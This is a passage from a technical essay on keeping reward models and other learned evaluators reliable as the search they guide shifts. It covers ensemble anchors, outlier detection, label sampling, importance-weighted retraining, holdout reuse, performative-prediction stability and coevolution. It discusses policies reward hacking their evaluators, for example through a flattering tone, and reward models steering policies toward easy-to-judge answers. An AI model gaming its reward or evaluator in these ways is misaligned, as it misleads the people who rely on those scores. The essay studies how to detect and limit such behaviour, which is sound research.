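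Engineers need an anchor from outside the ensemble to detect an error its members share. A stronger judge can serve as the anchor, but Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble's members. They suggest using two anchors with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, so that the noise cancels on average when engineers compare the two sets of measured errors. The anchor's training also affects what it detects. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, and it revealed less reward hacking than a general language model that had never seen those preferences.

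### Distance from the training data

KL divergence does not measure the direction in which a policy has moved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that overoptimisation often happens even under strict KL limits, for instance through a flattering tone.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance inside the reward model instead. It represents each output by a vector $z$ of the reward model's internal values and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

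$$D^2(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of these vectors for the initial policy's outputs. This is ordinary squared distance, adjusted so that a step counts for more in directions where the initial outputs varied little. A chi-squared test then identifies the outliers, and their share of the current outputs is the warning signal. At a significance level of 1%, about 1% of outputs should be outliers if nothing has changed.

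An excellent answer of a new kind is also an outlier, though, and the signal can't distinguish it from an exploit. The signal can also miss an exploit that was already common among the initial outputs. After retraining the reward model, engineers need to measure distance from its newest training data, because distance from the original policy no longer shows which outputs are unlike the data it was trained on.

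Some teams try to prevent problems by choosing prompts similar to the reward model's training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts from outside that data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. Its RLHF prompts came from the reward model's preference dataset, with mathematics and competitive programming left out. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts had lowered performance on a mathematics competition benchmark by 2%. Even with familiar prompts, the answers can still drift away from the reward model's training data.

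### Spending a limited label budget

Which outputs to label depends on what the labels are for. A random sample can be used to estimate the error rate. The highest-scoring outputs are the best place to look for exploits, because the search favours them. To improve the evaluator, engineers often label the outputs where its confidence is lowest.

Labels chosen for one purpose can be misleading when used for another. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs. People label the 100 with the highest scores and find that the evaluator is wrong about 60 of them. These labels are useful for repairing the evaluator, but they barely narrow down its overall error rate, which could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the other 9,900 scores are all correct, to 99.6%, if they are all wrong.

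Now suppose people also label 200 outputs drawn at random from the other 9,900 and find 10 mistakes, a rate of 5%. Weighting each group by its share of the outputs gives

$$0.01 \times 60\% + 0.99 \times 5\% \approx 5.6\%$$

Pooling the labels would give 70 mistakes in 300, or 23%. But if the search returns only the top 100 outputs, the relevant error rate is 60%. Engineers therefore need to record how they chose each output to label.

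Labelling the outputs an evaluator is uncertain about is a form of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples. For language reward models, it often does no better than choosing outputs at random, even though it is meant to save labels.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 comparisons of summaries. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one that looked most informative. They tried choosing the comparison with the least confident prediction, choosing the one an ensemble disagreed on most, and following a randomly picked ensemble member. None of these methods was significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

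The least confident predictions may often be for pairs that people disagree about, where one more label would improve the model little. Disagreement within an ensemble should distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty caused by a lack of data, but its rank correlation with the model's error was at most 0.36. All the ensemble members came from the same pretrained model, so they were probably too similar.

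Later results are mixed:

- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that its active method matched or beat the alternatives on most simulated control tasks when the labels were synthetic. With crowd-sourced human labels, no active method in the comparison beat its own random version.
- *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title for online DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons of its own answers. When the candidates already come from the current policy, a random choice is a strong baseline.
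- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) labelled pairs that the model considered nearly tied, and consistently improved on existing baselines, including in reward-model accuracy.
- Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, preferred pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. They matched or beat static baselines with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

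The two successful methods chose nearly opposite kinds of pairs. This may be because Melikidze and colleagues wanted data that would produce a better fine-tuned model, and a clear contrast is useful for that even if the reward model could already predict it. A team considering active selection should probably test it against random choice on its own task first. It can also use the random labels to estimate the error rate.

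### Surrogates in evolutionary optimisation

Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms have dealt with this problem for decades. When they evolve the shape of a wing, each candidate may need a slow simulation. They train a faster model, called a surrogate, to predict the simulation's result, and use it to score most candidates. *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation* (2013) explains that a surrogate is rarely accurate everywhere, because there are too few data for so many design variables. Engineers therefore combine it with the true evaluation, under rules called model management or evolution control.

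With generation-based control, every candidate gets the true evaluation in some generations, and the surrogate scores all of them in the others. With individual-based control, a few candidates get the true evaluation in each generation. A small hypothetical version runs as follows:

```
repeat for 50 generations:
    create 100 candidates by varying the current parents
    score all 100 with the surrogate
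    run the true evaluation on 10 of them
    retrain the surrogate with the 10 new results
    choose the next parents, using true results where available
```

This takes 500 true evaluations, instead of the 5,000 needed to evaluate every candidate. *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that relying on predictions alone can introduce false minima, which are candidates that are optimal only according to the surrogate.

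*Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems* (2019) describes two ways to choose the ten candidates to test. Engineers can take those with the best predictions, or group similar candidates and take a representative of each group. Testing the best predictions corrects the surrogate's overestimates, because overrated candidates rise to the top. But a candidate that the surrogate underrates stays near the bottom and goes untested, so that error can persist. Testing a representative of each group can correct both kinds of error.

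Another approach rewards uncertainty directly. *Un-evaluated Solutions May Be Valuable in Expensive Optimization* (2024) mentions the lower confidence bound, a rule from Bayesian optimisation. To minimise something such as drag, the rule picks the candidate with the lowest $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the prediction, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how much uncertainty counts. With $\kappa = 1$, a predicted drag of 10 with an uncertainty of 1 gives 9, and a predicted drag of 11 with an uncertainty of 4 gives 7, so the rule picks the second candidate for simulation although its prediction is worse. The rule needs a sensible estimate of $\sigma$, which ensembles of language reward models have not reliably provided.

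Sometimes nobody can run the true evaluation during the search. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) calls this the offline setting, where the surrogate has only a fixed dataset collected beforehand.

### Retraining on old labels

An evaluator can still adapt offline by reweighting its old examples, as Ackermann and colleagues did with comparisons. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) had already developed this idea for designing materials and molecules. They call the evaluator an oracle and use "autofocusing" to mean retraining it in step with the search.

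Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of a design $x$ under the training data and $p_t(x)$ its probability under the search in round $t$. The oracle predicts a distribution $p_\beta(y \mid x)$ for the property $y$ of interest, and retraining chooses its parameters $\beta$ to minimise the weighted loss

$$L_t(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p_\beta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_t(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

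An example that is three times as probable under the search as under the training data counts three times. This technique, called importance weighting, works because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

for any loss $\ell$, as long as the training distribution covers everything the search produces. The weighted average over old examples then estimates the loss on current designs. The full algorithm adds two steps to an ordinary search:

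```
fit p[0] to the training designs
train the oracle with equal weights
for t = 1 to T:
    draw new designs from p[t-1]
    weight them by how likely the oracle thinks they are to meet the goal
    fit p[t] to the weighted designs
    w[i] = p[t](x[i]) / p[0](x[i]) for every training example i   # added
    retrain the oracle on the training examples with weights w    # added
```

Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing by searching for superconductors with a high critical temperature, the temperature below which they conduct electricity without resistance. They could not measure every proposed material, so they fitted a model to 21,263 known materials and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained the oracle on data made to resemble the 80% of materials with the lowest critical temperatures, those below 73.8 kelvin. They ran six search methods ten times each, with and without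 autofocusing. The table gives the median true critical temperature of the designs that the oracle rated in the top fifth, and the oracle's root mean squared error on all the designs in the same round, both in kelvin.

| Search method | Median, fixed oracle | Median, autofocused | Error, fixed oracle | Error, autofocused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
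| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback | 49.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 148.3 | 29.4 |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 | 50.2 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

Autofocusing improved every method's designs. For conditioning by adaptive sampling, which keeps the search near the training data, it raised the chance of a top design beating the best training label from 0.11% to 3.78%.

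With autofocusing, the oracle's error fell for five methods but rose for reward-weighted regression. With a fixed oracle, the error for that method was 7.4 kelvin, about the same as the original oracle's error on its own training distribution (7.0 to 7.4), so the search had probably hardly moved. With autofocusing, the search reached better designs, but in a region where the oracle was less accurate.

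None of the six oracles kept its original accuracy with autofocusing. The lowest error was 11.1, well above the original 7.0 to 7.4. Most still lost less accuracy than a fixed oracle, and the designs were better.

### When the weights run out

Importance weighting can leave an oracle depending on very few examples. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 old examples have a weight of 0.5 and the other 10 have a weight of 50.5. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative, is

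$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(495 + 505)^2}{247.5 + 25{,}502.5} \approx 39$$

The thousand labels are only about as informative as 39 equally weighted ones, because ten of them have half the total weight. If one of those ten is wrong, the oracle may be wrong about a large part of what the search produces.

Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest monitoring this number and not retraining when it gets too small. For the results in the table, they also flattened the weights by raising each to the power 0.2. In the example, this would increase the effective sample size to about 978, but the ten important examples would have only 2.5% of the total weight, although they represent half of the search's outputs. Flattening makes the oracle more stable by bringing it closer to the one it was meant to replace. Without flattening, autofocusing still helped most methods, but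 the median for CMA-ES rose only from 42.1 to 45.1, which was not statistically significant.

Reweighting can't help where there are no old examples. If the ten heavily weighted examples did not exist, the other 990 would all have the same weight, and the effective sample size would be 990, which looks adequate even though half of the search's outputs would have no counterpart in the data. The average weight would be a better check, because it should be close to 1 when the old data cover the search, and here it would be 0.5. The only remedy is to label some new outputs.

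### How a validation set wears out

Engineers who update an evaluator usually compare several versions on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. Each comparison makes the set somewhat less reliable as a test.

Suppose the validation set has 400 labels, and 50 versions of an evaluator each have a true accuracy of about 50%, with independent errors. Each version's measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 400}$, or 2.5 points. The best of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winning version will look about 5.6 points better than it is. On new labels, its accuracy would drop back to around 50%. This happens because choosing among evaluators is itself a search that uses the validation set as a proxy. The effect is smaller for real evaluators, because successive versions make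 many of the same mistakes.

The damage is worse when earlier results influence what engineers try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout (validation) examples and 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the labels. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout but only 50% accurate on new data.

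Their solution is a reusable holdout, which the analyst can access only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each version the analyst wants to check, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it reports only the training accuracy, so the analyst learns very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, which itself has noise added, it reports the holdout accuracy with random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the simulation, the threshold was 4 points, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

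The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but only if few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Reward models often fit their training comparisons better than new ones, so almost every check could count toward this limit. The proof allows any other dataset to replace the training set, so using a second set of held-out labels could avoid this problem.

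The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For 50 checks accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the formula of Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.3 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. They did not intend these constants for practical use, and their simulation used less noise than the proof requires. A team with 400 labels can still use the method, but the guarantee won't apply.

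The proof assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution, but a moving search changes the distribution. A holdout set from the first round can still be good for judging first-round outputs but of little use for judging fifth-round ones, so engineers need new labels however carefully they have protected the old ones. Iterated RLHF supplies new labels in every round, but if the team uses one batch to choose among 50 reward models, the winner's score on that batch will again be too high.

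## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

Fresh labels describe what the search produces now, but retraining the evaluator on them changes the search's outputs again. Performative prediction is the study of such loops, in which a model changes the data it is next trained on. The field has precise results about when repeated retraining settles.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced performative prediction in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*. They give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges a borrower more because its model predicts a default, the higher payments make a default more likely. The bank's next model learns from records that the current model helped to create. In iterated RLHF, the reward model takes the place of the bank's model, and the policy changes in response to it, which changes the outputs people label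 next.

### Stable points and the condition for reaching them

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the model in use, and let $L(\theta' \mid \theta)$ be the average loss, or error, that a model $\theta'$ would have on the data that $\theta$ causes. Retraining picks the model that fits the data from the last model best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ L(\theta' \mid \theta_t)$$

A stable point is a model that this retraining step leaves unchanged, so it is the best fit to the data it causes. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that it causes, so it minimises $L(\theta \mid \theta)$.

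Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to converge:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.
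- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a minimum curvature. With a large $\gamma$, the loss has a steep-sided minimum, and tilting it slightly doesn't move the lowest point far.

A change of one unit in the model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$. This changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, which moves the best model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if this ratio is below 1, or $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most the ratio. After ten rounds, less than 0.1% of the distance remains with a ratio of 0.5, but up to 35% may remain with a ratio of 0.9.

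They also simulated loan applicants who adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and failed to settle for large ones. Only $\varepsilon = 0.01$ met the theorem's condition, so retraining can also settle in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

### An example with one number

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ that predicts the average of some data, and the average reacts to the prediction by becoming $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared loss, the best prediction is the average itself, so retraining gives

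$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

For squared loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, and the theorem requires the size of $\varepsilon$ to be below 1. (Here $\varepsilon$ can be negative, to show the direction of the reaction.)

| Reaction $\varepsilon$ | First five models, starting from 0 | Stable point | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | Converges to 2 |
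| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | Cycles between 0 and 1 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | −5 | Grows without limit |

When the reaction is negative, people respond to a prediction in ways that make it less accurate. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. The padding cycle described earlier works the same way.

Smaller updates can stop the cycle at $\varepsilon = -1$. Retraining overshoots the stable point, so moving only halfway towards the retrained value leads from 0 straight to 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the reaction reinforces itself so strongly that smaller updates only slow the growth. Half steps, for example, give 0, 0.5, 1.05, 1.66.

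Some loops have no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, every data point is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. This happens because the data change abruptly when the prediction crosses one half. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions a real jump of this kind in Wisconsin, where schools step in when a student's predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the student's actual chance jumps at that cutoff. A search that keeps only its top-scoring outputs also has a cutoff, so a tiny change in scores can alter which outputs it keeps.

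### A stable evaluator can still be wrong

Perdomo and colleagues use biased coins to show that a stable point need not be an optimum. Each coin has a mark $x$ of either $+1$ or $-1$. The model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta x$. The true probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\varepsilon\theta x$ is the reaction to the prediction. With squared loss, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

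If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model predicts that 75% of coins marked $+1$ will land heads, and 75% do. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% land heads. Its loss is still slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction makes the coins more predictable.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this steering, to distinguish it from learning. A reward model could also steer, achieving a low error by pushing the policy towards short, formulaic answers that are easy to judge. It would then count as keeping pace with the search under the definition used so far, even if the search had abandoned harder and more useful answers.

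Stable points and optima are close together when the reaction is weak (small $\varepsilon$) and the loss is strongly curved (large $\gamma$). Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance by $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. But both are defined by the loss on labels from the loop. If annotators consistently overrate confident answers, a reward model that reproduces their ratings perfectly has a low loss but still mismeasures the real goal.

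Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. Engineers can check for stability by retraining once on current data and seeing whether the new model does better. Checking for optimality would require the data that every other model would have produced. The levelling-off in Wolf and colleagues' later rounds therefore does not prove that their reward models had become accurate.

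### How the KL penalty limits the policy's reaction

In iterated RLHF, the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ depends on how far the policy moves when the reward model changes. The following derivation is not from the performative prediction papers, but it needs only the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the policy maximises average reward $R$ minus $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the optimum is

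$$\pi_R(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}}{Z_R}, \qquad Z_R = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The coefficient $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ has nothing to do with the smoothness $\beta$. Suppose that retraining replaces $R$ with $R'$ and changes no output's score by more than $\delta$. Then

$$\log \pi_{R'}(y) - \log \pi_R(y) = \frac{R'(y) - R(y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}} - \log\frac{Z_{R'}}{Z_R}$$

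The first term is at most $\delta/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in size. Every term in the sum $Z_R$ changes by a factor between $e^{-\delta/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and $e^{\delta/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so the second term has the same limit. Together they give

$$\left|\log \pi_{R'}(y) - \log \pi_R(y)\right| \le \frac{2\delta}{\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

If no score changes by more than 0.1 and $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.1, the limit is 2 nats, so no output's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of 7.4. Halving $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ weakens the penalty and doubles the limit to 4 nats, a factor of about 55, for the same score changes. With Wolf and colleagues' coefficient of 0.0001, the limit would be 2,000 nats, which is too high to restrain anything in practice.

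The policy often reacts much less than the limit allows. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't move the policy. The reaction comes closest to the limit when the update raises the score of a very rare output by $\delta$ and lowers all the other scores by $\delta$. An update that accidentally creates a new exploit could look much like this.

The formula also suggests why it is risky to continue from the last policy. If each round uses the last round's policy as its reference, and every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to

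$$\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_1(y) + R_2(y) + \dots + R_T(y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. The rewards add up. After five rounds with similar reward models, the policy has moved as far as it would in one round with a fifth of the penalty. If the first reward model gave an exploit two undeserved points, those points remain in the sum until later reward models have taken off two points between them. A policy that restarts from the supervised model answers only to the newest reward.

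### Assumptions that neural reward models break

The convergence theorem does not apply directly to a neural reward model because the model's loss is not convex in its weights. Even for a linear reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss, a form of log loss, is not strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo point out that log loss lacks the required curvature at individual data points without a regularisation term, such as a penalty on large parameters.

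The theorem fails without strong convexity. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and the data point $y$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$. The loss is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Unless retraining starts exactly at 0, it jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The theorem also assumes that each round has unlimited data and finds the exact best model for it. Perdomo and colleagues give a guarantee for finite samples, but the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which makes it useless for text.

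Finally, the data must depend only on the current model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a world without memory, which reacts to each model as if it were the first. Restarting the policy from the same supervised model nearly meets this condition, but continuing from the last policy does not. The theorem still helps identify what makes a loop less stable, such as a policy that reacts strongly or a reward model that can change a lot when the data changes slightly.

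### When the feedback is strong

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that where plain retraining fails, a better algorithm is unlikely to find the stable point efficiently in general. Once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. A solution always exists in these problems, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding it in every case. When the model has many parameters, the problem remains this hard even if the loss is quadratic and the data react linearly, as in the one-number example.

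These results concern the worst case, so particular loops can be much easier. Engineers can also add regularisation to the evaluator's loss to increase $\gamma$ until the ratio drops below 1. However, Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the stable points worth finding.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by drawing a model at random from a mixture for each decision. They consider any no-regret learning method, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A uniform mixture of all the models the method has produced is approximately stable, and becomes more stable with more rounds. This holds without any assumption about how the data react.

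Retraining on all the data collected so far is one method that qualifies, if the loss is strongly convex. In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, the prediction becomes the average of all past data points, and the sequence 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on approaches 0.5. The swings shrink because each new batch has less influence than the one before. This gives some theoretical support to keeping old comparisons in iterated RLHF.

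For a reward model, a mixture would mean drawing one past version at random and training a policy against it alone. This differs from averaging the versions' scores, which Wolf and colleagues did, because each policy adapts to the one version it is trained against.

The guarantee also assumes that the parameters stay within fixed limits, and a model can be stable just because it has reached one of them. If $\theta$ must stay between 0 and 10 in the one-number example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, retraining settles at 10. The data then average 13, so the stable model's prediction is off by 3, compared with 1 at the start.

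Using many models is expensive if each one requires a new round of training and labelling. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of rounds to roughly $d\log(1/\tau)$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerance $\tau$. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, an evaluator with ten adjustable weights would need roughly 46 rounds for a tolerance of 0.01, and the smallest reward model in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, with 70 million parameters, would need more than 300 million rounds.

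If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, engineers can replace the new method's mixture with a single model that has the average parameters. But the method needs a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a case with a non-convex loss in which no mixture is even close to stable, so the guarantee doesn't apply to neural reward models.

### What retraining converges to

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) makes a stronger assumption about the data and gets a more hopeful result. He assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model. If $f_t(x)$ is the current model's score for an item $x$, the average outcome $y$ for that item is

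$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \alpha f^*(x) + b f_t(x)$$

where $f^*$ is the stable signal, such as the quality of a video, $\alpha > 0$ is its strength, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty $\lambda f(x)^2$ on large scores then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + b f_t}{1 + \lambda}$$

Repeated retraining converges to $\frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda-b}f^*$ whenever $|b| < 1 + \lambda$. If 90% of the outcome comes from the model's own ranking and 10% from quality, retraining without a penalty still converges to quality, but 35% of the initial error remains after ten rounds.

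With a large enough penalty, retraining can settle even when the feedback is stronger than the signal. In the one-number example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the signal is 1 and $b = 1.2$. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ makes the model converge to 3.33 instead of growing without limit, but the data average 5 there, so the model underestimates them by a third. In general, retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its scale, so the scores rank items correctly even if they are all too large or too small. Hardt shows that rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the direction, for positive feedback of any strength.

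A correct ranking is enough to choose the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

The correct ranking also depends on the feedback being equally strong for every answer. Suppose one answer has a signal of 2 and no feedback, and another has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.8. Without a penalty, their stable scores are 2 and $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, so the worse answer ranks first.

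In RLHF, the policy mostly changes which outputs people see, and an annotator who doesn't know the reward model's score should judge a given output the same way in every round. If so, $b$ is zero. Hardt proves that changing how often each item appears then doesn't affect the best model, provided that the model can fit every item separately and each distribution covers the same items. One round of retraining would be enough under those assumptions. But reward models have limited capacity, and the search keeps finding outputs that were practically absent before. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama found that the best reward model does change with the policy under these conditions.

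The feedback on the labels is stronger when another model supplies them, especially a judge trained on its own earlier verdicts. Without a stable signal or a penalty, the update is $f_{t+1} = b f_t$. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, all the scores shrink towards zero and the judge stops distinguishing good outputs from bad. If $b$ is 1, its initial scores never change, and if $b$ is larger, they become more extreme.

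An evaluator loop therefore needs some labels that don't depend on the evaluator, such as exact test results or human judgements made without seeing its scores. Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own output gives an idea of how many. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and engineers discard the old data, the error halves about every seven rounds. If they keep all the old data and add the same mix each round, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If they keep the old data but add only fresh data, it takes about as many further rounds as have already passed. So keeping old data damps cycles but slows the correction of early mistakes, particularly when most of the labels come from the loop.

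Labels that don't depend on the evaluator can still be wrong. If annotators prefer longer answers in every round, whatever the reward model does, that preference is part of the stable signal, and retraining will converge to it as reliably as to quality.

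## Arms races between solutions and tests in evolutionary search

Competitive coevolution evolves a population of candidate solutions alongside a population of tests. A solution gains fitness (the score that selection uses) by passing tests, and a test gains fitness when solutions fail it. Selection therefore updates the evaluator to make the current solutions fail, whereas engineers retrain a reward model to agree with labels. When coevolution works, tests that every solution passes die out and harder ones replace them.

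O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe the general algorithm. With 100 members in each population, a simple version runs as follows:

```
create 100 random solutions and 100 random tests
for each generation:
    pair solutions with tests and run the contests
    fitness of a solution = share of its contests that it won
    fitness of a test     = share of its contests that it won
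    in each population:
        select the fitter members as parents
        create the next generation by mixing and mutating the parents
```

With 100 solutions and 100 tests, running each solution against one test takes 100 contests per generation, but a solution's fitness then depends heavily on which test it meets. Running every solution against every test gives more reliable fitness values but takes 10,000 contests. Many algorithms compromise, for example by placing both populations on a grid and running contests only between neighbours.

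Co-evolving solutions and tests doesn't require knowing in advance how good a solution is, but the result of each contest between a solution and a test has to be correct. This is easy to ensure for a sorting program, because anyone can check whether the output is in order, so any test the program fails reveals a real fault. When a learned judge rejects an answer, however, the judgment may be wrong.

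### Sorting networks and parasites

*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) credits the first use of coevolution in evolutionary computing to Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. Hillis was looking for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two given positions if they are out of order. In 1962, the shortest known network for 16 inputs had 65 comparisons, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. By 1969 the record was 60, and it was still 60 when Hillis wrote.

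A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts any other sequence. For 16 inputs there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sequences of zeros and ones, so a network can be checked on all of them, without relying on the evolving tests.

Hillis first evolved networks without evolving the tests. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, scored each by the share of test cases it sorted, and let the better half breed with their neighbours for up to 5,000 generations. He gave all of them the same first 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share. The shortest working network he found had 65 comparisons. After the first few generations, almost all the networks sorted most of the test cases, so most tests no longer helped tell good networks from slightly worse ones.

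He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and its fitness was the number of them that the network at the same grid location failed to sort. The best network now had 61 comparisons.

Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. First, when a flawed design spreads through the population, tests that exploit its flaw spread too, so the design loses its advantage and evolution doesn't get stuck on it. Runs with fixed criteria tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but runs with evolving tests were still changing after tens of thousands. Second, testing took less computation, because a few well-chosen cases per network were enough.

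The comparison between the two numbers has several weaknesses. Casas criticises the paper for measuring performance poorly, and Hillis reports only his best networks, without the number of runs or the spread of results. Generations with parasites took less computing time, so those runs could go on for longer, and some of the gain may come from the extra search. Hillis tried changing the test cases over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he described only the evolved version in detail. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain required tests that adapt.

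### Five ways an arms race can fail

Cycling is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose everyone in population X plays rock and everyone in population Y plays scissors. The populations then take turns switching to the move that beats the other's current move.

| Change | X plays | Y plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | Scissors | X |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Y |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | X |
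| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Y |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | X |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Y |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | X |

Each time a population changed, it went from losing all its contests to winning all of them. After six changes, both populations were back where they started.

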